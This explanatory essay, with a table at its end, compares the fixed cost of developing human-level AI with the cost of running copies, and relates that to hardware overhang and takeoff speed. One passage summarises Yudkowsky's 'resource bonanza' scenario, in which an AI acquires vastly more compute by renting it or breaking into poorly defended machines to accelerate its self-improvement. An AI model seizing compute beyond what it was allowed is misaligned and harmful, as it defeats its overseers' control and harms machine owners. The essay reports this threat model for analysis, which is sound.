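# The cost of the first human-level AI, the cost of further copies, and the speed of AI takeoff

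## What would it mean for human-level AI to be costly to build and cheap to copy?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly any intellectual job about as well as a competent human professional. Building the first system may take enormous spending on research and computing, but each further copy may cost little, because the finished system is software and anyone who has the file can duplicate it.

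Some forecasters conclude that the world would pass quickly from having no human-level AI systems to having millions. They reason that once researchers have put in the effort to develop one advanced system, making many more takes very little, so a huge number could soon follow. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* presents this argument and a rebuttal.

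That argument makes three claims: the first human-level system will be expensive to build, copies of it will be cheap to run, and these two facts together will make takeoff fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable or far more consequential. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A system could be expensive both to build and to run. Or the copies could be cheap and still change little, because each one replaces a program that was only slightly worse, which is the objection AI Impacts finds persuasive.

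### Four costs

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. A big model can have trillions of parameters, which are stored together in one file as the model's weights.

Training is the one-off computation that sets the parameters. The training program feeds the model a vast number of examples, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce those errors. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Inference is the computation each time somebody runs the trained model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may break "unbelievable" into "un", "believe"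 and "able" (USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026, a guide for the US Congress). For every token the model writes, the computer has to work through a large share of the parameters again.

Both kinds of computation are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI.

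A developer faces four different costs, which are often confused. The first is the cost of finding a method that works, which covers researchers' salaries, trial runs and failed experiments. It can exceed the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. A rival who learns from the leader what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The second is the cost of the training itself. The developer pays both of these fixed costs only once, before the first unit exists.

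Another cost is that of running one copy, meaning one running instance of the trained model, which occupies chips and uses electricity for as long as it works. The last is the marginal cost, the cost of running one more copy, which can differ from the cost of the copy before. A developer with idle chips pays for little beyond the electricity, while one without them has to rent or buy. *GATE* assumes that when the whole world is buying on a large scale, each further unit of computing costs sharply more, because the chip supply chain can't expand quickly.

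A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it can easily be copied onto an ordinary hard disk. But according to Epoch AI, running one instance of a leading model takes a few dozen graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, while training it takes tens of thousands. At the H100's price, three dozen of these processors cost about a million dollars. Whether copies are cheap therefore depends on the cost of running the model (inference), and hardly at all on the cost of storage.

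We can't work out what the labour costs from the million dollars alone. One set of chips can often serve many requests at once, which makes each piece of work cheaper. But the model may need a hundred attempts at something a person gets right the first time.

### The average cost of a year's work

A better unit than the copy is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of running AI that does as much of a given kind of work as one person. That could be a twentieth of a copy, or fifty copies. Let F be the fixed cost of research and training, N the number of worker-years that the system supplies over its useful life, and r the cost of running it for one worker-year. Then:

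average cost per worker-year = F/N + r

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) use an expression of the same form to work out when a firm should replace an employee with AI. They divide the training cost by the number of deployments and add an operating cost.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $50 billion, about what OpenAI has committed to spend on all computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the running cost r is $10,000 per worker-year. If the system supplies only 1,000 worker-years, each one costs about $50 million on average, and nobody would hire it for ordinary work. If it supplies 10 million, each one's share of the fixed cost falls to $5,000 and the average cost falls to $15,000. The table adds a middle case and a second running cost for comparison.

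| Worker-years (N) | Fixed cost per worker-year (F/N) | Average if r = $10,000 | Average if r = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000,000 | $50,010,000 | $50,200,000 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | $510,000 | $700,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $205,000 |

*Illustrative figures, with F = $50 billion.*

As the fixed cost is spread over more work, the average cost falls toward r but never below it. If a professional costs an employer $100,000 a year and r is $10,000, the AI becomes cheaper on average once N passes $50 billion divided by the $90,000 difference, or roughly 556,000 worker-years. If r is $200,000, the AI never becomes cheaper than the professional, however many copies run.

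The two costs also affect different decisions. A company considers F when deciding whether to build the system. Once it has spent that money, leaving chips idle won't recover it, so the decision to run another copy depends on whether the copy's work is worth more than r. A huge development cost is therefore weak evidence about how widely people will use the system.

The developer's supply of chips and the amount of work customers have to hand over both limit N. Time limits it too, because a better model may replace this one after a year, and this one would then stop adding worker-years.

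F and r also depend on each other, because a developer can often get the same performance from a smaller training run and more inference, or the other way round. *GATE* puts a tenfold cut in training as equivalent to between ten and a hundred times more inference, and the swap works only within a limited range. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines how scaling up training or inference changes the total computing that a system uses over its lifetime. Where training makes up nearly all of the total, ten times more inference barely changes it. Where deployment makes up nearly all of it, ten times more inference raises the total almost tenfold, while ten times more training raises it only about threefold, because the developer then has to run a larger model. So a company that reached human level through inference scaling, meaning heavy computation on each task, could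 end up with a modest F and a high r, which would make copies easy to create but expensive to run.

### Drugs, software and experts

Many products are expensive to develop but cheap to produce afterwards. A drug company spends years on discovery and trials, and can then make each pill cheaply. Each pill still requires a factory and ingredients, though, and only one patient can take it. An extra copy of ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, costs even less. It costs almost nothing to make, and almost nothing to run because the customer already owns a computer that is idle most of the day.

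Human-level AI would fall somewhere between the two. The weights can be copied as easily as any software, but each working copy needs hardware that someone has to build and power. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats large AI models as a textbook case of economies of scale, in which average cost falls as output rises. It also raises the question of how many inferences it takes to replace one human worker and what they cost in total, which businesses need to know.

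Training a second surgeon costs about as much as training the first, and the first surgeon's years of practice don't pass to the second. An AI developer pays for a skill once and can then copy it. Banerjee and Singh build their model on this difference, which they assume and have not measured. Epoch AI notes that paying only once can justify spending far more on training a single model than anyone could spend on training a single person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that an operator can copy a system's memory along with its code. An instance that had spent a month learning a company's accounts could be copied a thousand times, and every copy would keep what it had learned.

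### Why "human-level" is a blurry standard

AI has overtaken people at different tasks at different times, not at everything at once as the phrase "human-level" suggests. Computers passed people at arithmetic long ago. Genewein and colleagues list much harder feats by recent systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet systems that excel on difficult tests also fail at some basic tasks, a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged".

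In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues measured this unevenness by scoring models on ten mental abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its overall score was 57%. By the time a system meets the human standard on its weakest ability, it will be far past that standard on its strongest, so the first "human-level" AI will probably be superhuman at many things. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that the comparison with humans has no fixed reference point.

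The same copy of an AI might do the work of fifty people in one occupation and half the work of one person in another, so the "human-equivalent worker" makes sense as a unit for counting only within a given kind of work.

The term "human-level AI" is also ambiguous about price. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguishes a machine that matches human thinking at any cost from one that does so at the price of a human, and argues that the first could plausibly arrive years before the second. AI Impacts (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level. The expert surveys that AI Impacts cites concern machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", which makes low running costs true by definition. To investigate the price of human-level AI, we need a definition that leaves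 it open, such as one based on competence alone.

### Takeoff and discontinuity

Forecasters measure takeoff between different points. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to AI that vastly exceeds people. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures it from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), to the point when AI could automate all of them.

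Davidson's measure depends directly on the number of copies. In his terms, AI can *perform* a task once it is capable enough, but it can *automate* the task only when enough copies can run to replace everyone who does it. If a system could perform nearly every task but only a hundred copies could run, it would automate almost none of them. The number of copies affects Bostrom's measure less directly, mainly through whatever the copies contribute to building the next, more capable system.

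A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts, the ratings of the best chess programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of ordinary progress. Jumps of more than ten years' worth seem to be rare in any technology. Progress can also be extremely fast without being discontinuous, if it stays on a curve that people could have drawn in advance.

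The number of human-level AI systems will at some point go from zero to one, which is technically an infinite jump. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every new product has one, including the Xootr scooter on its first day of production. A harder test is whether a broader measure jumps at the same time, such as how much intellectual work machines can do for a given sum of money, which people will already have been improving with less capable programs.

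## Will the computers or the software be ready last?

The number of copies of the first human-level AI that could run in its first weeks depends on how much computing hardware exists by then. Running such a system requires affordable, sufficiently powerful computers and software that uses them well. If the software is ready first, there will be little hardware to spare for copies when the computers arrive, but if the computers are ready first, there may be a great deal.

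### The hardware argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected the computers to be ready last. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines forecasts of this kind. ("Singularity" is an older word for runaway growth in machine intelligence.) The forecasts rest on the premises that inexpensive computers will have more processing power than a human brain within several decades, and that once such power is cheap, people will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades. It follows that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

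Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised the talk that he and Shulman gave on the subject. That version of the argument allows 30 years for the software and adds the premise that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. Sandberg thought this premise moderately plausible, partly because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. He found the hardware premise more plausible. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to human-level software, since people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to write the software.

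Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware does lead to better AI, but that the link is weak in many fields. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use bigger datasets. But better software often brought bigger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence.

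*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives an example from outside AI. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

Sandberg argued that AI research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. Key ideas are rare, and researchers often can't design the next experiment until the last one has finished. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. If he was right, software progress would be slow and irregular however cheap chips became.

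This evidence is weaker now, because people mostly used the hardware of 1970 to 2010 for other things, and nobody had yet tried using billions of dollars' worth of it to train a single model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that computing power correlates strongly with what models can do, and predicts that AI progress will slow if the growth of computing power slows. That is closer to Moravec's view than to Sandberg's.

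### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

In the more original part of the 2010 argument, which covers what happens after the first system arrives, Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to its hardware. Its owners can use extra hardware to run it faster, run a bigger version or run more copies. So the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much hardware is available when it starts.

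If the hardware is ready last, researchers will already know what program to run, and they will run it as soon as anyone can afford a big enough machine. Sandberg pictured a project using the future equivalent of a leading supercomputer, or of all Google's servers. One copy would take up nearly all of the project's hardware, so a second would have to wait for more. Early growth would then follow the supply of chips, at about the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

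If the software is ready last, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle with it, and by the time they succeed, a single copy needs only a small part of the hardware they can afford. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the money that would have bought hardware for one copy at the start of a 20-year delay buys enough for about 1,000 copies at the end. After 40 years it buys enough for about a million.

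Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by fairly gradual growth, while pessimists should expect it late, followed by a sudden explosion. They thought it hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive late and then grow gradually. If software causes the delay, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so a longer delay means that more copies can run once the software is ready.

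Hardware could still be ready last even if human-level AI arrives late. Chip progress could stall while the software catches up, or running a human-level AI could take far more computing than most people guessed. Estimates vary enough to allow the second possibility. Sotala cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP per second for simulating a human brain in real time, and a forecast that this much computing would cost a million dollars somewhere between 2019 and 2044. If the top of the range is right, human-level AI could arrive 25 years later than if the bottom is right, and just as gradually.

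Sandberg considered the late, sharp case more dangerous. After decades of disappointment, few people would be preparing for success, and there would be little time to make the systems safe. The first developer to succeed would gain a large advantage, which would tempt developers to cut corners. He suggested building institutions in advance, or even slowing Moore's law on purpose, but didn't expect either to happen, because it is hard to keep up expensive protection against an event that seems unlikely.

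### What "hardware overhang" means

Sandberg called the spare computing in the software-last case a "hardware overhang", a phrase already in use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied it to speed as well as quantity. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that a processor of the time ran two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. He thought computers were so far ahead of AI theory that the right program could suddenly bring high-grade thinking up to computer speed.

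Yudkowsky also described a "resource bonanza," in which an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take 50 years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or breaking into badly defended machines. Every later improvement to its code takes effect on all that hardware. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can start a chain reaction.

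AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term more plainly, as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. In that case, there are probably many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first system is very expensive and such systems stay rare for a while.

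Since then the term has picked up other meanings. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found no agreed definition among researchers and advised people to avoid the term or define it each time. He preferred to use it for the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar sense to ask whether a legal limit on training would lead to a burst of progress once it ended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the concern that cheap hardware would let more groups build advanced AI, in the worst case anyone with a personal computer. These newer uses concern who can train a system and how big it can be, while the number of copies that can run depends on the older kind of overhang.

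### Brain emulations

Much of the early thinking about copies concerned whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. This would require good scanners, a good model of how neurons behave and a very powerful computer, but not a theory of intelligence, because the simulation would copy an existing brain.

Sandberg thought that with brain emulation, hardware was more likely to be ready last, which would make the transition gradual. If AI seemed likely to arrive late and suddenly, he suggested, it might be worth speeding up work on scanning and neuroscience so that emulations came first. Studying emulations might also reveal how thinking works, and so lead to AI while hardware was still scarce. But progress in neuroscience could stall too. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, and the same overhang would exist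 when the first good emulation arrived.

Sotala compares copying a digital mind (an emulation or an AI) with raising a person. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and many people need further training before they can do productive work. Copying a digital mind takes very little time. The supply of hardware is the main limit on the number of digital minds, as food and medicine are for human populations.

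*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) follows the economist Robin Hanson in arguing that people would keep making copies of an emulation as long as each copy could earn more than the rent on its computer. The extra copies would push wages down and rent up, and copying would stop when the two were equal. So even with perfect software, copies would be cheap only until there were enough of them to use up the spare hardware.

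Shulman also saw a way to get more work out of the same hardware. People do their best work when they are rested and interested. The operator of an emulation could save it in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations.

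Two years earlier he had worked out what an overhang of emulations might lead to. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, imagines a project whose emulations have just become cheaper to run than its engineers are to hire. Let s be the knowledge the project has built up, in researcher-years, h its stock of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then:

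ds/dt = h × e(s)

Knowledge grows faster when there are more emulated researchers, and their number depends on the amount of hardware and the efficiency of the software, which improves as knowledge grows. In the simplest case, efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge doubles at regular intervals. Ten times the hardware then makes each interval a tenth as long. Shulman expected a government to give such a project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. Since a few thousand people had been making good progress until then, he thought millions of copies would set off an explosion.

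This is hard to reconcile with what he and Sandberg said in 2010. If 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, then millions of copies working side by side should also run into the serial bottlenecks. Running each copy faster would speed up the thinking, but not experiments that take a fixed time. An overhang therefore helps a project less if it can only be used to run more copies, and not also to run them faster.

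### Training leaves spare hardware behind

Today's developers seem to be in the hardware-last case. They have a method that gives better results with more computing, and they buy as much as their investors will pay for. The second phase of Colossus, an AI chip cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, took nearly $10 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI. Scaling up a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times more, and nobody knows whether it would pay off. If the 2010 argument is right, the first human-level system developed on such a cluster should leave hardly any room for a second copy.

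It wouldn't work out that way, because the developer has to train the system before running it. Let B be the developer's computing capacity in FLOP per second and R the capacity needed to run one copy, so that B/R copies can run at once. When Sandberg wrote that the first AI would be close to the limit of what its makers could afford, he took that limit to be the cost of running it, which makes B about equal to R. That is reasonable for an emulation, whose content comes from a brain scan, or for a program that people write by hand, because running the finished mind could well be the computer's most demanding task.

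Training a neural network takes much more computing power than running it. If training takes T operations and must finish in t seconds, the cluster has to perform T/t operations per second. A developer who can only just afford the training therefore has B = T/t, and when the training ends the same machines can run T/(tR) copies. If training uses tens of thousands of processors and each copy needs a few dozen, the cluster can run at least hundreds of copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates a million or more for a human-level language model.

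| Last missing piece | Computing available on arrival | Copies that can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to run the AI | About R | About one |
| Hardware to train the AI | About T/t | T/(tR), which is many |
| Software | Whatever developers can afford by then | Many, and more with each year of delay |

So there can be an overhang even when everyone was waiting for hardware. It differs from the one Sandberg had in mind because the spare machines belong to the developer, who can switch them to running copies without buying or seizing anything. The number of machines is also limited, so once copies fill the cluster, further growth has to wait for new chips or more efficient software. The number of copies would therefore jump and then climb more slowly. The jump will probably be smaller because the developer will want some of the machines for training the next model.

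The older kind of overhang also played a part. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Those chips turned out to work well for training language models, so AI developers could draw on a large industry that gamers had paid for.

How much hardware a project can add after its first success depends on how much it already has. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, on Nick Bostrom's book, notes that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A university team with one supercomputer could plausibly do this. A company that already owns a $10 billion cluster would find it much harder, because few buyers can spend ten or a hundred times as much and the chips may not exist. Heavy spending before human-level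 AI arrives therefore leaves less room for a sudden expansion afterwards.

The claim that a hardware-limited takeoff would keep to the pace of Moore's law also depends on each copy continuing to need the same amount of computing. If the first copies found ways to halve that amount, twice as many could run on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can use improved software in AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

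## How costly is the first system to build, and why is running it so much cheaper?

The best guide to the cost of the first human-level system is what the leading developers spend now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May that the company expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at about $16 billion, nearly half of the $34 billion that Stan (2026) gives for all of the company's spending that year in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

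OpenAI plans to spend much more. In February 2026 it told investors it was targeting about $600 billion for computing, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

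These totals overstate the cost of building one system, because they include serving customers and developing the company's other models. The cost of a single training run understates it. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Sixty thousand chips running for 120 days at $2.25 per chip-hour would cost about $390 million. The cost could range from $130 million, using the lowest of each estimate, to $1.2 billion, using the highest.

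Single runs haven't become much more expensive than that, as far as outsiders can tell. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That series counts electricity and wear on the chips, not rent, so it isn't strictly comparable with the GPT-4.5 figure. Developers now disclose little about their largest models, so the database may be missing some more expensive runs.

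### Most research computing goes to experiments

A company can spend billions on research computing even when its biggest training run costs a few hundred million dollars, because the final run comes at the end of a long search. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

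That estimate covered one company in one year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training total comes from a guess about one video model. Without the company's video models, the figure falls to about 12%. The sample is small, but the three companies differ greatly in size, and all of them spent most of their research computing budget on something other than the final run.

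These are shares of dollars spent. The final run's share of operations performed is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job.

The final training run can shrink while the cost of development grows, so judging that cost by the final run alone can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's. Over the same period, its spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion.

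These figures allow a rough estimate of F, the fixed cost in the formula for the average cost of a worker-year. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers, so research took some $8 billion. If research also takes half of the $50 billion in 2026, research computing for 2024 to 2026 comes to about $38 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of the GPT-4.5 run. Some of that paid for products that a human-level system wouldn't need, such as video generators, but the total leaves out salaries, which made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a model in an older Epoch AI study. A fixed cost in the tens of billions therefore seems about right for a system that arrived at the end of 2026, and a later one would cost more if spending keeps growing.

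### Six operations per parameter to train, two to run

The running cost is easier to work out, because it follows from the arithmetic inside a language model. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to write one token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.)

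Training begins with the same 2N operations, because the model has to make a prediction before the training program can measure the error. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to that error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4N. Each training token therefore costs 6N. If the training data contain D tokens:

training the model = 6ND FLOP

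writing one token = 2N FLOP

training ÷ one token = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

So training a model takes as much compute as generating three times as many tokens as there were in the training data. The size of the model cancels out. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses the same two rules and gives the example of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, a ratio of a trillion to one.

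Suppose a larger model has a trillion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, using chips that can do 10^15 FLOP per second, reach a quarter of that speed in practice, and rent for $2 an hour each. Denain and Wu use a similar method, with chips running at 15 to 35% of top speed during the main part of training.

| | Training the model | Writing one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^12 |
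| Time on one chip | 67 million hours | 0.008 seconds |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $133 million | $0.0000044 |

*Illustrative figures. The training would occupy about 31,000 chips for 90 days.*

A million tokens, enough for several novels, would cost about $4.40. A 5,000-token report would cost about two cents, or one six-billionth of the training cost.

Real running costs are higher than this because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data to arrive from memory. Denain and Wu assume only 5 to 20% of top speed for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model mostly generates its own attempts at problems. At 5%, a million tokens would cost $22 instead of $4.40. Long documents also require extra arithmetic that isn't included in the 2N rule. These corrections matter a lot to a customer's bill, but even a tenfold increase in running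 costs would only lower the ratio from 30 trillion to 3 trillion.

The ratio is so large because of D, the number of training examples. A model needs trillions of examples to become competent, but any one job then needs only a few thousand or a few million tokens. By contrast, a surgeon may train for 15 years and practise for 30, a ratio of one to two.

The gap also widens as models grow. To get the best model for a given amount of training compute, developers increase the data (D) in proportion to the parameters (N), at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute, 6ND, then becomes 120N², while the compute to run the model stays at 2N per token. A training run 100 times bigger therefore produces a model that has 10 times as many parameters and needs only 10 times as much compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson found roughly this pattern in language models going back to 2012, with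 compute per token close to the square root of training compute. If human-level AI took 100 times more training than today's models, that alone would make each token about 10 times as expensive.

### Moving the cost from training to running, and back

The calculation so far assumes a standard ratio of training data to parameters and a model that gives a single, direct answer, but developers can change both.

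Developers can spend more on training to make the model cheaper to run. The simplest way is to train a smaller model on more data than its size would normally justify, which researchers call overtraining. Another way is pruning. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, researchers train a model, delete the fifth of its parameters that are closest to zero, train the remainder again from the start, and repeat. After about ten rounds, only a tenth of the parameters are left, and the process has used about 4.5 times as much training as the original model.

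In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce answers generated by a larger one. The developer pays for the large model, the answers and the small model's training, but afterwards only has to run the small model. Sometimes another company pays for the large model. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

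Other methods use more computation when the system runs. A game-playing program can search through more moves before it chooses one. A language model can write many answers to a question for a second program or a person to pick the best, or it can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. All of these methods let a smaller model, which is cheaper to train, match a bigger one.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far each method can go before it stops being worthwhile. They set that limit at the point where a tenfold reduction on one side requires more than a millionfold increase on the other.

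| Method | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | Up 16 times | Down 5 times |
| Pruning | Up 5 to 10 times | Down 10 times |
| Searching through moves | Down 40 times | Up 40 times |
| Many answers, hard to check | Down 10 times | Up 28 times |
| Many answers, easy to check | Down 1,000 times | Up 1,000,000 times |

*The largest swaps that keep performance the same, rounded, from Villalobos and Atkinson.*

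As a rule of thumb, each method cuts either training or inference compute by a factor of ten but raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Developers can combine methods that work in different ways, such as overtraining and search, but two methods that both shrink the model will interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, except where answers are easy to check.

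The swaps can also become impossible. In the board game Hex, weak programs needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training. Strong programs needed less extra search, but near perfect play, no amount of training could replace the search. The millionfold figure in the last row is the least certain. It is extrapolated well beyond the data from AlphaCode, a program that wrote solutions to programming problems that a computer could test automatically. On a set of mathematics problems, writing more answers eventually stopped helping.

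The study dates from 2023, when a model either wrote out its reasoning or didn't, so it gives no figure for long reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and users can often choose how much. Reasoning is probably now the most important of these methods, so the table is a better guide to the older methods.

The main reason copies might be expensive to run is that the first human-level system may rely on heavy inference. If it does, its developer could later move that cost into training by using the slow, expensive system's answers as training data for a cheaper one.

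### Why the two bills end up similar

In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the rule above costs as much as writing 30 trillion. So a year of running the models cost about as much as training one, even though writing a single token costs only a 30-trillionth as much as the training. One copy writing 100 tokens a second would take about 9,500 years to produce 30 trillion tokens, while all of OpenAI's copies together would take about ten months at the rate Altman gave.

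Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this near-match was no accident. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) to train a model and 100 to run it for customers. If ten times more training cuts the compute needed to run the model at the same quality to a tenth, the developer can use 10 on each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. A developer who used 100 on training and 1 on running could save just as much by cutting training to 10 and letting running rise to 10.

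The same reasoning applies to small changes. Raising the training budget by 1% saves about 1% of what the developer spends on running the model. This is worth doing whenever the developer spends more on running the model than on training it, so the developer keeps raising the training budget until the two amounts are equal.

The exchange rate doesn't have to be one for one. Let T be the computing spent on training and I the computing spent on running the model over its whole life. Suppose that β more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training save α orders of magnitude of running. Going a fraction t of the way along that trade makes the total:

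10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I

If T and I were already the cheapest combination, a tiny step in either direction leaves the total unchanged. Setting the slope at t = 0 to zero gives βT = αI, and from this:

training's share of the total = α / (α + β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, two-thirds of the compute should go to training. If the total is 300 zettaFLOP, that is 200 for training and 100 for running the model. A developer who used 150 for each could reduce the total to 283 by using about 26% more compute for training and about 37% less for running the model.

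With the figures from Villalobos and Atkinson, this formula gives a training share that varies little between methods. Overtraining, which trades 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 0.7 of running compute, gives training 37% of the spending. Generating many answers that are hard to check gives it 59%. For spending on one to be ten times spending on the other, α would have to be ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the methods has a ratio near either.

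Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million people each using 1,000 tokens a day, or 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size in the standard way takes as much compute as generating about 10 trillion tokens. Running it for a year would therefore take about ten times as much compute as training it, and the developer would do better to train a smaller model for longer. They also cite a comparison between two families of small models, one with standard training and one with extra training. The standard models used less compute overall up to about 200 billion tokens of use, and the models with extra training used less beyond that.

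The weak point, as Epoch AI acknowledges, is that the methods may reach a limit. Once a developer has made a model as small as it can be, extra training won't reduce the cost of running it, and that cost will keep growing if demand does. Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know how popular it will be.

### What the companies' accounts show

The accounts of four developers give a rough test of the argument.

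| Developer and period | Research computing | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
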